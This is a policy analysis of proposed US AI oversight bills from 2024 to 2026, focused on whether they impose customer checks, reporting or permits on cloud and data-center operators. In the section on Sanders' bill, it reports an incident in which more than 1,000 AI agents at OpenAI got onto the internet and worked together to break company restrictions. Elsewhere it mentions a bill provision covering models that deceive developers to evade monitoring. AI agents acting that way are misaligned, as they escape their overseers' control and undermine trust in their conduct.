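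Some advocates welcomed the bill, including Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called it a serious attempt at transparency and accountability (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). PRIA, a site that tracks legislation, shows that Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026 and lists no roll-call votes on the bill.

### Compute in the 2025 bill

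The Risk Evaluation Act gives compute providers no immediate duties, unlike S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill with a know-your-customer requirement. The Act applies to whoever designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered model, or takes steps to start training one. Google would have duties for its own models but not for renting computing power to Anthropic. A company that only rented out chips would not have to identify its customers, report a large training run or cut off a customer's access, and the department would have no power to inspect it.

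Compute providers do appear in the plan for permanent oversight. The Secretary would have to outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud deployments. This goes further than the 2023 framework, and in one respect further than Microsoft's blueprint, which suggested reports on large uses of compute but no constant monitoring. The bill doesn't specify whether cloud companies would do the monitoring, what they would have to disclose or whether they would have to refuse any customers. Congress would need to pass another law before any of it became compulsory. Until then, Tern's cloud company could rent it 50,000 chips for a run above 10^26 operations without asking whether Tern had joined the testing program.

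## Which 2024 proposals put duties on clouds and data centers?

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) proposed a regulator with some authority over compute providers. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced it on December 19, 2024, nine months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. S. 5616 expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

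Two other 2024 proposals included duties for compute providers. In April, the Center for AI Policy drafted a model bill that would have required a permit for AI hardware. In August, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters check their biggest customers, including American ones.

### The AI Safety Review Office

S. 5616 grew out of a framework that some of the same senators published in April 2024. In the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, as recorded in AGORA, they called for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of future frontier models, to reduce biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They left open which federal body should provide that oversight.

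The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office could consider chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but it could not require developers to test for anything else, such as whether a model can escape human control.

A model had to meet three conditions to fall under the bill:

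- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
- It was general-purpose, or its developer designed it for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or a few related fields.
- People in the United States could use it.

The last condition is awkward because some of the developer's duties apply during training, when a model may have no users. The senators presumably meant to include models intended for American users. The Secretary of Commerce had to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could adopt them.

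Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to follow the office's safety testing standards and separate federal cybersecurity standards. It would also have to run an evaluation designed by the office, submit the results and give written notice that it intended to release the model. The evaluation would compare what a person could do with and without the model's help, so a model that only repeated a chemistry textbook should pass.

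The office could then choose whether to review the model. It would have 90 days from accepting the notice, though the bill set no limit on how long acceptance could take. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit release but had to explain why. The developer could ask for another 90-day review or appeal to the Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

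### Why this is not quite a license

Under S. 5616, a developer could go ahead if the office did nothing, whereas a licensing law makes the developer wait. The office could also lose its chance to block a model if it was slow to notify the developer, which it had to do within five days of finishing a review.

American merger law has a similar structure, but companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before they can complete the deal. They can then go ahead unless somebody stops them. S. 5616 contains no explicit waiting period, so a developer could arguably submit its notice and publish the model the next day, while the office was still deciding whether to open a review. If the developer had published the model's files for anyone to download, a later prohibition would do very little about copies already made. The bill allowed the Secretary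 to fix this with rules on timing, but did not require such rules.

The office would also have no power to stop training. Tern Labs, the hypothetical startup, could train a model with 10^26 operations and use it internally without the office's permission, because "deploy" in this bill means giving access to someone outside the company. A cloud company would therefore have no training license to check. It could also host a prohibited model without violating the ban on release, because the definition of "deploy" covers only the developer's actions.

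The Center for AI Policy called S. 5616 the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. That seems a fair comparison with earlier bills, though the Center's own model bill was much stricter.

### What compute providers would have to do

The bill puts some compute duties on the owners of data centers and others on the companies that sell chips or rent out computing power. Amazon and Google would have both sets of duties.

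Anyone who owned a data center able to perform 10^20 operations per second would have had to report it. The report would have needed only the location and the owner's name, not the number of chips, the names of customers or any large training runs. The duty would also have applied to companies that don't rent out computing power, so it would have covered Meta's in-house data centers. If Tern had built its own large data center, the office would at least have known where it was.

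Companies that sell advanced chips or provide infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) would have to follow know-your-customer (KYC) standards, but only for foreign customers. At a minimum, they would collect:

- the customer's name
- its internet address, where there is one
- the place where it would use the product
- its beneficial owners

They would also have to keep this information, report customers or transactions that could threaten national security, and tell the office how they were following the standards. In January 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, had proposed a similar check on foreign cloud customers.

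The U.S. Senate bill sets no minimum order size for these checks. Its definition of IaaS covers storage and ordinary processing as well as AI chips, so a Norwegian student who rented one small server would have to go through the check. An American company would not have to, even if it rented 100,000 AI chips.

The office could fine any company that broke the rules up to $1 million a day, including a cloud company that skipped its checks or a data center owner that failed to report. That is a severe penalty for a missing report, but less so compared with the revenue from a large rental. Tern's order for 50,000 chips was worth $216 million over ninety days, or $2.4 million a day. A cloud company that took an order of that size from a foreign customer without the required checks could pay the maximum fine and keep more than half of the revenue.

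The office would have had trouble finding such a company because it would have depended on companies' own reports. The bill allowed it to verify developers' cybersecurity but gave it no explicit power to inspect data centers or audit cloud companies' customer files. The Attorney General could also have gone to court to enforce the bill.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second?

The answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which engineers measure in bits. TIMEWELL lists Nvidia's H100 at about 1,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit. For a data center at the reporting threshold, that gives:

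16-bit: 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 chips

S. 5616 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision, so the owner of 75,000 H100s could argue that the site was below the threshold, and the office could argue that it was well above. At TIMEWELL's price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that hardware would cost roughly $2 billion. The office probably has the better argument, because the bill refers to a site's "theoretical maximum" capacity, which is higher in 8-bit arithmetic.

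Newer chips lower both numbers. If a chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, a site reaches the threshold with 40,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic or 20,000 in 8-bit. Some recent Nvidia chips offer even faster 4-bit arithmetic, which would widen the gap between the chip counts on the two sides of the argument.

Export controls already avoid this problem. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which takes the bit length of each operation into account, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* explains. Multiplying the H100's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits gives the same rating at 16 bits (1,000 × 16 = 16,000) as at 8 bits (2,000 × 8 = 16,000). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI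 chips, which fits an H100's rating of about 16,000. Under a threshold of 800 million units, the owner of 75,000 H100s would clearly have had to report.

The next calculation is how long a site at the threshold would need to train a covered model. At 40% utilization, it would need:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

This assumes that the developer trains at the same precision used to measure the site. A site with 50,000 H100s reaches 10^20 only in 8-bit arithmetic, and the run would take about 58 days in 16-bit.

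Smaller sites can do the same work more slowly. A data center with 20,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, but it is below the threshold at either precision, so its owner would not have to report it. The office's list would therefore show where somebody could train a covered model quickly but leave out some slower sites that could also be used. Cutting the threshold to 10^19 would add most of them to the list. Reporting would be little work for the extra owners, since they would give only a name and a location.

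### Three customers

The foreign-only rule depends on how the bill defines a "United States person". The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, any entity organized under American law, including its foreign branches, and any person in the United States. The bill treats everyone else as a foreign person.

Suppose three customers each ask to rent 50,000 chips from an American cloud company. Fjordlight is an invented Norwegian developer that would use the chips from Oslo. Fjordlight Delaware is its wholly owned subsidiary, incorporated in the United States. Tern is an American startup.

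| Customer | Status under S. 5616 | Does the cloud company have to check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fjordlight, renting from Oslo | Foreign person, because it is neither an American entity nor in the United States | Yes |
| Fjordlight Delaware | United States person, because it is organized under American law | No |
| Tern Labs | United States person, for the same reason | No |

Fjordlight could avoid the check by ordering through Fjordlight Delaware. The same people own and control both companies, and the engineers could all stay in Oslo. Asking about beneficial owners might reveal this, but the cloud company has to ask only after it has classified the customer as foreign. Setting up a Delaware company takes a few days and costs a few hundred dollars.

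Congress could have closed this loophole by treating an American company with a foreign parent as a foreign person, but Tern would still be exempt. The senators were worried mainly about foreign adversaries and terrorists, so leaving out American developers makes some sense as a national security rule, but less sense for a regulator that also has to check whether American developers follow its standards.

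The cloud company also needs a way to separate foreign customers from American ones. It could ask every customer, including American ones, where it is incorporated, but S. 5616 does not require proof. A Norwegian engineer visiting Boston would count as a United States person during the trip.

### A permit for the hardware

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a far more powerful regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a permit system, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. The Center meant it as a draft that lawmakers could borrow from, even if no member of Congress introduced it.

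The draft sorted AI systems into tiers, according to thezvi's section-by-section account in *RTFB*. Systems trained with less than 10^24 operations would at first have no restrictions. Above that, a developer would have to register its training plan, including the location and any cloud services it meant to use, and test the system every month. If the system did too well on certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it. "High-concern" systems, which had dangerous abilities or were close to the frontier, would need permits.

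The proposal had separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the finished model's files and deployment. Three judges, chosen at random from the agency's own, would normally decide each application within 60 days. The permits were true licenses, because a developer whose application failed could not legally start.

The hardware permit is the part of the Center's proposal that matters most for compute providers. It would cover a specific collection of chips, and the agency would grant or refuse it based on the applicant's plans for identifying and controlling customers, for cybersecurity and for preventing physical theft. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint had also proposed licensing data centers, but it was vague about how far operators should check their customers. In thezvi's account, the Center's customer checks have no exemption for Americans, so a cloud company would probably have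 had to check all three of the customers above.

A company would need a new hardware permit whenever it substantially changed or added to its hardware, a practical problem for large cloud companies, which add chips all the time. thezvi thought this was reasonable only if permits were quick and cheap when nothing was wrong. The draft also left most of the standards to the new agency, so a cloud company could not tell from the text what kind of customer check would be good enough.

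Jules Robins, who reviewed the draft at thezvi's request, pointed out that it did not address developers who could train a frontier model without gathering specialized chips in one place. thezvi expected such training to remain very inefficient for some time. The objection has grown stronger as distributed training has improved. A hardware permit would still work for the largest data centers, but a developer that could spread a training run across many small ones would need them less.

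Anyone who trained a system after the agency refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was a misdemeanor carrying up to a year. As thezvi noted, this difference gives people an odd incentive not to apply.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower draft that exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. The 2024 draft had started regulating developers at 10^24 operations, which cost about $1.4 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Under the new draft, independent auditors would examine the largest systems, and a federal office would use their findings to decide on deployment permits. AI data centers would still have to meet minimum standards for security and KYC.

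### California's board and its clusters

California's SB 1047 would also have created a state regulator. An early version of the bill put a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent it yearly certificates of compliance and reports of safety incidents. Lawmakers later replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, had agreed to specify the board's structure and responsibilities in more detail.

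In the final bill, the board's main job was to approve regulations, such as updates to the compute threshold and rules for auditors. It would not have licensed developers or cluster operators, and California's Attorney General would have enforced the law. The new board was therefore fairly weak, although the bill's duties for compute providers were fairly strong.

SB 1047's duties covered any customer with a large enough order, so the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify Fjordlight, Fjordlight Delaware and Tern, but not the Norwegian student. Under S. 5616, the duties depended on the customer's nationality instead.

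Selecting customers by the size of their training runs suits AI oversight better than selecting them by nationality. A training run is no safer because the developer is American, and very few customers can afford one at this scale. The Assembly committee similarly argued that the bill was not onerous for developers because it affected only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

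SB 1047 did not cover some compute that S. 5616 would have covered. Its cluster duties began when a customer used the machines, so a company that trained models only on its own chips had no customer to check. Such a company might have had duties as a developer but would not have had to report its data center. SB 1047 also used the 10^20 threshold without specifying a numerical precision, so California would have faced the same dispute over whether 75,000 H100s met it.

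After vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the duties on operators of computing clusters.

### Privacy for cloud customers

Identity checks make cloud companies collect and store personal details about many people who have done nothing wrong. Hackers could steal the records, and a government could demand them. These risks matter more for someone who rents a small server to run a website critical of their government than for a developer spending $200 million on chips.

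S. 5616 addresses part of this objection. The KYC standards would have to include privacy protections for customers' personal and business information, and the office would need procedures to protect what companies sent it. Providers would not have to look at customers' code, data or models. But the bill let the under secretary decide how strong those protections would be and how long companies should keep the records. It also gave customers no way to find out about or challenge a report that they might be a security risk, although it let developers appeal if the office blocked a model.

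A minimum order size would better protect privacy. SB 1047 would have required providers to collect more information about each customer, but from very few customers, nearly all of them companies. S. 5616 could have included Americans and still required far less personal information overall if it had applied its checks only to customers renting thousands of AI chips.

### The five coverage questions

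| Coverage question | S. 5616 | Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the compute provider have its own duties? | Yes | Yes, it needs a permit for hardware used for high-concern AI | Yes |
| Must it identify its customers, including domestic ones? | Foreign customers only, whatever the size of the order | Yes, apparently including domestic ones | Yes, foreign and domestic, but only for very large orders |
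| Must it report facilities or large uses? | Facilities only, by owner and location | It must apply for a permit for its hardware, which the agency would also track | No, but it must show records to the Attorney General on request |
| Must it refuse or stop an unlicensed customer? | No, and there is no training license to check | It needs a plan for controlling customers, which the agency would judge | It must be able to shut a customer down, but the bill does not specify when |
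| Can the government inspect and penalize it? | Fines of up to $1 million a day, but no explicit power to inspect | It could refuse a permit, and some violations are crimes | It could see customer records and seek up to $10 million for related violations |

Under S. 5616, Tern's order for 50,000 chips would have gone through without an identity check. If the office counted operations in 8-bit arithmetic, it might have known the data center's address, but not that Tern was using the data center. Under SB 1047, the cloud company would have asked Tern who it was and whether it meant to train a covered model. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, the cloud company would have needed a permit for the chips and Tern would have needed another for the training run. The agency could have refused either permit before the run began.

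## Do the 2026 Commerce Department bills reach compute providers?

The three leading bills of December 2026 are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. According to published accounts, all the bills' duties fall on developers. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute because it would let the government limit the inputs a developer uses to build a model, but that limit would apply to the developer, not to the company that rents it chips.

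### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the draft with four other House members on June 4, 2026. The draft came days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

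The draft would have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. So far, CAISI exists only because the Commerce Secretary created it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish risk reports and hire CAISI-approved private auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation. Tern Labs, the invented startup, would pay its cloud company that much to use 50,000 chips for about ten hours.

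The draft addressed data centers, but the data center provisions listed in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concern energy efficiency.

The draft's most disputed part was its preemption of state law, which would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Scott Peters, one of the draft's sponsors, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

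On July 23, the same six members introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. They kept the transparency rules, audits, incident reports and an emergency power, and narrowed preemption to three functions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, whereas S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have required Senate confirmation.

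The sponsors also brought several definitions closer to state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while state laws used a revenue test only to identify large developers. The July bill adopted the states' approach. It also added a type of incident the Forum had found missing, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

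LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and the new version does not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, although Trahan said they were still talking.

### How the July bill used compute

The July version is no longer current, but it shows how the sponsors first used compute in their definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train one.

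The bill then separates developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and a government-licensed organization would also assess its safety work.

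Tern's $216 million training run would make it a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. At two dollars per chip-hour, a developer could buy about 7 × 10^26 operations, enough for about seven runs at the threshold, before its spending reached $1 billion. The revenue test leaves a bigger gap, because a developer must meet both tests to count as large. A startup with no revenue could spend $5 billion on chips and still avoid these duties.

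Cloud companies are outside all three groups unless they also train models. Google could qualify because it trains its own. CoreWeave probably would not, because its customers start the training runs, even though the runs take place on its machines. The bill does not define compute provider, cloud service, data center or customer. Lawmakers usually define the businesses they intend to regulate, as S. 5616 did with infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS). The omission suggests that the sponsors were not planning duties for compute providers, though a later section of a bill can add its own definitions.

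The July bill would still have affected cloud companies indirectly. A large developer's framework has to explain how the developer protects unreleased model files from theft and tampering. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their files mostly in rented data centers, so both would need security promises in their rental contracts. If a cloud company broke such a promise, the developer could sue, but the government would still be checking the developer's framework, not one from the cloud company.

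A cloud company would also have had trouble working out which customers were frontier developers, because the threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Suppose Tern downloads a free model that somebody else trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it with another 10^25. The result could count as a frontier model, but the cloud company would see only an order for a tenth of the threshold, worth about $14 million.

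The new Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. This may have reassured smaller companies that the rules would not gradually spread to them, but it fits the technology poorly. The Under Secretary would have to take more efficient algorithms into account, and they are a reason to lower the threshold.

### A license for the auditors

The license in the July bill is for private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), that would check AI developers. To get a license, an applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, how it would have developers fix any problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.

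The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out.

This gives auditors a strong reason to look for risks. It is less clear how they would decide what counts as too risky. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. These include a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, carried out by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. An auditor might have to weigh a small chance of such an attack against faster drug discovery, and two honest auditors could easily disagree.

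Supporters of IVOs argue that private auditors can adapt faster than legislation. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wanted verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results.

The main practical problem is that few such auditors exist. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation also relied on certified assessors who did not exist yet, and that the assessors and many of their testing methods would take years to develop. If Congress overrode state laws before then, there could be a period with no working rules at either level. The industry group NetChoice objected to the June draft because it thought audits and data sharing could put companies' trade secrets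 at risk, according to the Washington Examiner.

The July bill defines an IVO's assessment as a review of a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls. An IVO might see that developer's cloud invoices during the review, but it would have no reason to visit Tern or Tern's cloud company. IVOs could check cloud companies too, because customer files and usage records are easier to audit than a model's dangerous abilities, and banks' auditors already do similar work.

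### The three bills in December

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released the text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. The table is based mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of advanced models | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
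| Who tests the models? | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What can the government block? | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and dangerous models in an emergency |
| Who enforces the law? | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI |
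| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reportedly, only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime. It resembles drug approval more than a driver's license, because developers would need permission for each model. Hashim and colleagues also think the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. That approach has become firmer since the voluntary reviews in June. A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

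Suppose the MONITOR Act is in force and Tern orders its 50,000 chips. Tern would need approval to release its model but not to train it, so the cloud company would have no training license to check before supplying the chips. It could check for release approval later, if Tern wanted to sell access to the finished model from the same servers. Congress could require cloud companies to ask for proof of that approval before they host a new frontier model. This duty would be fairly light because few companies release such models.

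The SAFE AI Act would apply at an earlier stage than the MONITOR Act's approval, because government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, as well as before release. This would close the gap that S. 5616 left for internal use. The evaluators would still get involved only after training, or during it if they were already working at the developer.

Rep. Sara Jacobs argued for government oversight in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that "No industry gets to police itself". As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would give cloud companies little reason to ask what their customers are doing.

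The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is more relevant to cloud companies. According to Jacobs' office, it would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". In practice, stopping a model means shutting down the chips that run it, and a cloud company often owns those chips. If the government can give orders only to the developer, it has to rely on the developer to obey and still be in control of the model. Letting the government send the same order to the cloud company would be a small addition to the bill and could save hours.

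None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whether those laws apply to developers or compute providers. California could try again to pass SB 1047's duties for operators of large clusters. Under the June draft, a court might have treated those duties as rules on AI development and blocked them for three years. But a state law would be easier to avoid than a federal one, because a developer can rent chips in another state.

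### The five coverage questions

Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline mentions duties for cloud companies or data centers. This is weak evidence that the bills contain no such duties, since a short summary of S. 5616 could easily have left out its reporting rule for data centers. In the table, "not checked" marks a point that depends on the full text of the bill.

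| Coverage question | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the compute provider have its own duties? | Not checked. The July version did not define compute providers. | Not checked | Not checked. The reported duties are for developers. |
| Must it identify its customers, including domestic ones? | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
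| Must it report facilities or large uses? | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Must it refuse or stop an unlicensed customer? | Not checked. The reported licenses are for auditors. | Not checked. The reported approval is for releasing a model, not for training it. | Not checked. A customer could be subject to a limit on inputs or an emergency order. |
| Can the agency inspect and penalize it? | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked. The sponsors mention civil penalties, but not for compute providers. |

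### A limit on inputs

One provision of the SAFE AI Act could restrict compute directly. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as Hashim and colleagues quote it. Compute is an obvious input, and others might include training data and the work of researchers or AI agents. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

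A limit on a developer's compute does not impose a duty on its supplier. Suppose CAISI limits Tern to 10^26 operations of development work every ninety days. If Tern rents 50,000 chips, reaches the limit on day 58 and keeps going, only Tern has broken the law. The cloud company may not know about the limit.

If the cloud company had its own duty, it would have to ask, before supplying the chips, whether a limit applied to Tern. It could then calculate that about 32,000 chips would reach the limit in ninety days and refuse to supply more. If it supplied 50,000 anyway, CAISI could penalize it as well as Tern.

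Tern could still split the order between two cloud companies. Even if neither company reported Tern's usage, a government evaluator working inside Tern could ask for all its cloud bills and add them up. This is an advantage of the SAFE AI Act's design, but it works only for developers CAISI already knows about.

Cloud companies' records work better for a limit on development inputs than for a training threshold. Billing data can't separate failed experiments from the final training run, but a limit on development inputs should count both.

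The limit presumably should not count the compute a developer uses to serve its customers. The records are less helpful for identifying that compute, because a cloud company can't normally see whether a running model is answering the public's questions or doing AI research for its developer. CAISI would need evaluators inside the developer to tell the two uses apart.

Checks on new orders would also do little about the largest developers, which already have access to huge numbers of chips. At the speed assumed for Tern's chips, the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. A limit on OpenAI would mostly affect how it used chips it was already renting. CAISI would therefore need regular reports of total use, and the cloud companies could produce most of the figures from their billing systems if Congress gave CAISI the power to ask for them.

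## What would a wholly new AI department or charter authority cover?

Three plans from 2026 would create an AI regulator outside the Commerce Department, where other bills would put one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants a National AI Charter Authority, modeled on bank regulation. Several AI companies want a private body funded by the industry. Published accounts of these plans describe no duty for cloud companies to check their customers, but Jayapal's plan would force some of those companies to break up.

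### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that only match people across a wide range of tasks.

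The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the usual American one and the same as the European Union's. The pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

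A chartered company would still need permission for each model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Taken literally, the ban on deception would cover a model that bluffs at poker, so the department would have to decide which kinds of deception count.

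Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders and Casar's summary. The summary does not define the term, which usually means that the government dissolves the company.

The Sanders bill would require Tern Labs, the invented startup, to get a charter before it started building its model, whereas the MONITOR Act would require approval only for the model's release. Under the Sanders bill, a cloud company could therefore check for Tern on a list of chartered companies before supplying any chips, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that the cloud company would have to.

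The lower threshold also makes an illegal run harder to notice. With 50,000 chips, Tern would reach 10^25 operations on day 6, after spending about $14 million. With 5,000 chips, it would take 58 days, but the smaller order would attract much less attention. Reports from cloud companies would therefore be more useful under this bill than under one with a threshold of 10^26.

A cloud company could still be prosecuted without having any duties of its own, because general federal law lets prosecutors charge anyone who deliberately helps another person commit a federal crime. If Tern told its cloud company that it was training an illegal model and the company kept supplying chips, both could face charges. This gives the cloud company a reason not to ask what Tern is training. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company that simply followed its normal sales process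 would be hard to convict. An explicit duty to ask would prevent cloud companies from avoiding liability this way.

Some cloud companies would need a charter because of their other businesses. Amazon sells access to AI models, including its own, so it would probably count as a seller of advanced AI. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out chips, probably would not. Even Amazon's charter might not set conditions on how it rents out chips.

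### Data centers in other bills

The September 3 summary does not mention American data centers. Its closest reference to hardware is to export controls, which it lists among the ways to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence.

Sanders had already addressed data centers in a separate bill, introduced in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Energy Department would publish a detailed quarterly report on each AI data center and could use inspections and subpoenas to verify the data. The new AI department would need access to those reports, which would not necessarily show who is renting each data center.

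Senator Mark Warner's data center bill would require any site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose its electricity and water use, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a site would reach that level with about 18,000 chips. Warner's bill would therefore cover the data center with 20,000 H100s that S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have missed. It would not cover a site with 5,000, which is enough for Tern to pass Sanders's threshold within two months.

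### Pausing before China does

Sanders argues that AI companies are already losing control of their systems. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites an incident that became public in July, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI were reported to have gotten onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

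The main objection is that China could keep developing the technology while American companies stopped. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and the United States could do the same with China (quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements.

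This only partly answers the objection. The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 bound both countries at once and let each inspect the other's sites, but the Sanders bill would pause American development without waiting for a treaty. Inspectors for an AI treaty would need to know where the large data centers are, so the sponsors have a good reason to add facility reports to the bill.

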